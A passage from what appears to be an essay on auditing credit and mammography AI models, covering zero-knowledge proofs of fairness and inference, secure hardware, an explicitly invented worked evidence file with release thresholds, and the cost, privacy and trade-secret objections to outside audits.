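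Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, proved the size of a credit model's gap in approval rates on 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They split the applications into 32 batches. Proving the gap took under 4 seconds per batch, or about two minutes in total, and proving a measure of calibration took about 15 seconds per batch. The proved gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full held-out data, a difference that sampling can explain.

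This demonstration works, but it is narrow. Uddin and colleagues list nine checks that a bank supervisor might want and have built two of them. Their software can't yet handle gradient-boosted trees, a common type of credit model. They also found that a placeholder code in the mortgage records had been read as a real, extreme value, which distorted the fairness figure. A proof guarantees only the arithmetic, so it would not catch errors in the data.

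Proving that a model treats similar people alike is less practical than proving fairness statistics about groups. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports that in one earlier system, the time needed to prove this individual fairness grows exponentially with the size of the network. Systems that prove group statistics handle larger models but give weaker guarantees.

The time needed to prove that a particular language model produced an answer has fallen quickly. zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (2026) reports proofs that are 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token, partly because of faster hardware. At Sable's speed, proving a 1,000-token loan decision by a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 16 to 24 seconds. A lender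 with 50,000 applications a month could prove all of them in 9 to 14 days on a single graphics processor. Sable doesn't yet hide the model, but it cites another 2026 system, FlashProve, that does so at a similar speed per active parameter.

Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving the covered calculations for one 512-token challenge took 131 seconds, not counting the much longer time needed to commit to the weights.

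Secure hardware is a faster alternative. The company runs the test inside a protected part of a processor, and the processor signs a statement of what it ran. Uddin and colleagues note that this works at almost normal speed but requires trusting the manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before.

Neither method shows that the test was good. A proof typically covers one test dataset, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind these certificates can fail in practice. If the company knows the test data when it commits to a model, it can build one that does well on those cases and badly on others. The auditor should therefore choose the data after the company commits to a model. Even then, a proof can't supply the missing outcomes of refused applicants or correct a wrong diagnosis in the reference standard.

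### A worked evidence file

The figures below are invented. The lender piloted its model on 20,000 applications for small loans and followed the borrowers for 12 months. A language model reads the applicants' documents, and the credit model refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%. The lender also gave loans to a random 400 of the 2,640 applicants the model refused.

| Claim | Measure (95% interval) | Data | Who can re-run it | Blocks release if |
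|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults match actual ones | 5.1% defaulted (4.7–5.4%), against 4.9% predicted | 17,360 approved applicants | Regulator or auditor, at the lender's office | Any of the interval is over 1 point from the prediction |
| Refused applicants are high-risk on average | 50% defaulted (45–55%) | The random 400 | Regulator or auditor, at the lender's office | Any of the interval is below 20% |
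| Applicants over 60 get loans nearly as often as others | Approval-rate ratio 0.86 (0.84–0.89) | 2,000 applicants over 60 and 18,000 others | Regulator or auditor, at the lender's office | Any of the interval is below 0.80 |
| Rewording an application rarely changes the decision | 0.4% flipped (0.2–0.7%) | 3,000 pairs that the auditor wrote | Anyone with query access | Any of the interval is above 1% |

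The diagnostic model reads mammograms. A screening service tested it on 30,000 women whose scans the developer had never seen, and counted every cancer found within three years.

| Claim | Measure (95% interval) | Data | Who can re-run it | Blocks release if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It flags most cancers | Sensitivity 60% (56–64%) | 500 women with cancer | Auditor, at the screening service | Any of the interval is below 50% |
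| It does not recall too many women | 6.0% recalled (5.7–6.3%) | All 30,000 women | Auditor, or a hospital using its own scans | Any of the interval is above 7% |
| It also works for women with dense breasts | Sensitivity 56% (49–64%) | 160 women with dense breasts and cancer | Auditor, at the screening service | Any of the interval is below 50% |
| Hospitals get the version that the auditor tested | 0 of 300 scores differed (under 1%) | 300 random scans from a silent trial | Each hospital | Any score differs |

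The loan model passes, but the mammogram model doesn't, because the interval for women with dense breasts extends down to 49%, below the limit. The 160 cancers in this group are too few to tell whether the model is bad for these women. If sensitivity stayed at 56%, about 250 cancers would be enough to bring the whole interval above the limit. The developer could also exclude women with dense breasts from the stated use, but the screening service would then need another way to read their scans.

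A different assessor might reasonably choose other limits, but nobody should change the 50% limit to 48% after seeing the result. The loan file also needs a version check, like the one for mammograms, that covers both the credit model and the language model.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Companies object that audits are expensive and could leak their models or their customers' data. Casper and colleagues suggest preventing leaks with methods from other fields. An auditor can run tests through a remote connection without receiving the model's weights, or work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors already do. Developers' own employees may be more likely than auditors to leak information, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

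Trade secrecy is less of an obstacle to outside audits than it may seem, because outsiders found some of the best-known failures without studying a model's weights. The Michigan researchers used the Epic model's scores and their own patients' records. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the health software's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted. An auditor of a loan or diagnostic system should therefore ask for case records and test data before asking for the weights.

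Those records contain people's debts and illnesses, so sharing them creates a privacy problem. Bringing the model or the auditor to the data is usually safer than sending out copies. The screening service in the example can run the test itself and give the auditor only totals, but the auditor should still be able to inspect a random sample of scans and diagnoses on site. Otherwise, the auditor would have to trust the service's count of cancers.

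Cost is the strongest objection, particularly for small banks and rural hospitals. Those that buy the same product could share the cost of one detailed audit of the vendor. But a shared audit can hide local problems. Under Local Law 144, auditors may combine data from several employers, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that published the audit. Each buyer would still need a smaller test with its own cases and threshold, and the vendor's contract would have to allow it.
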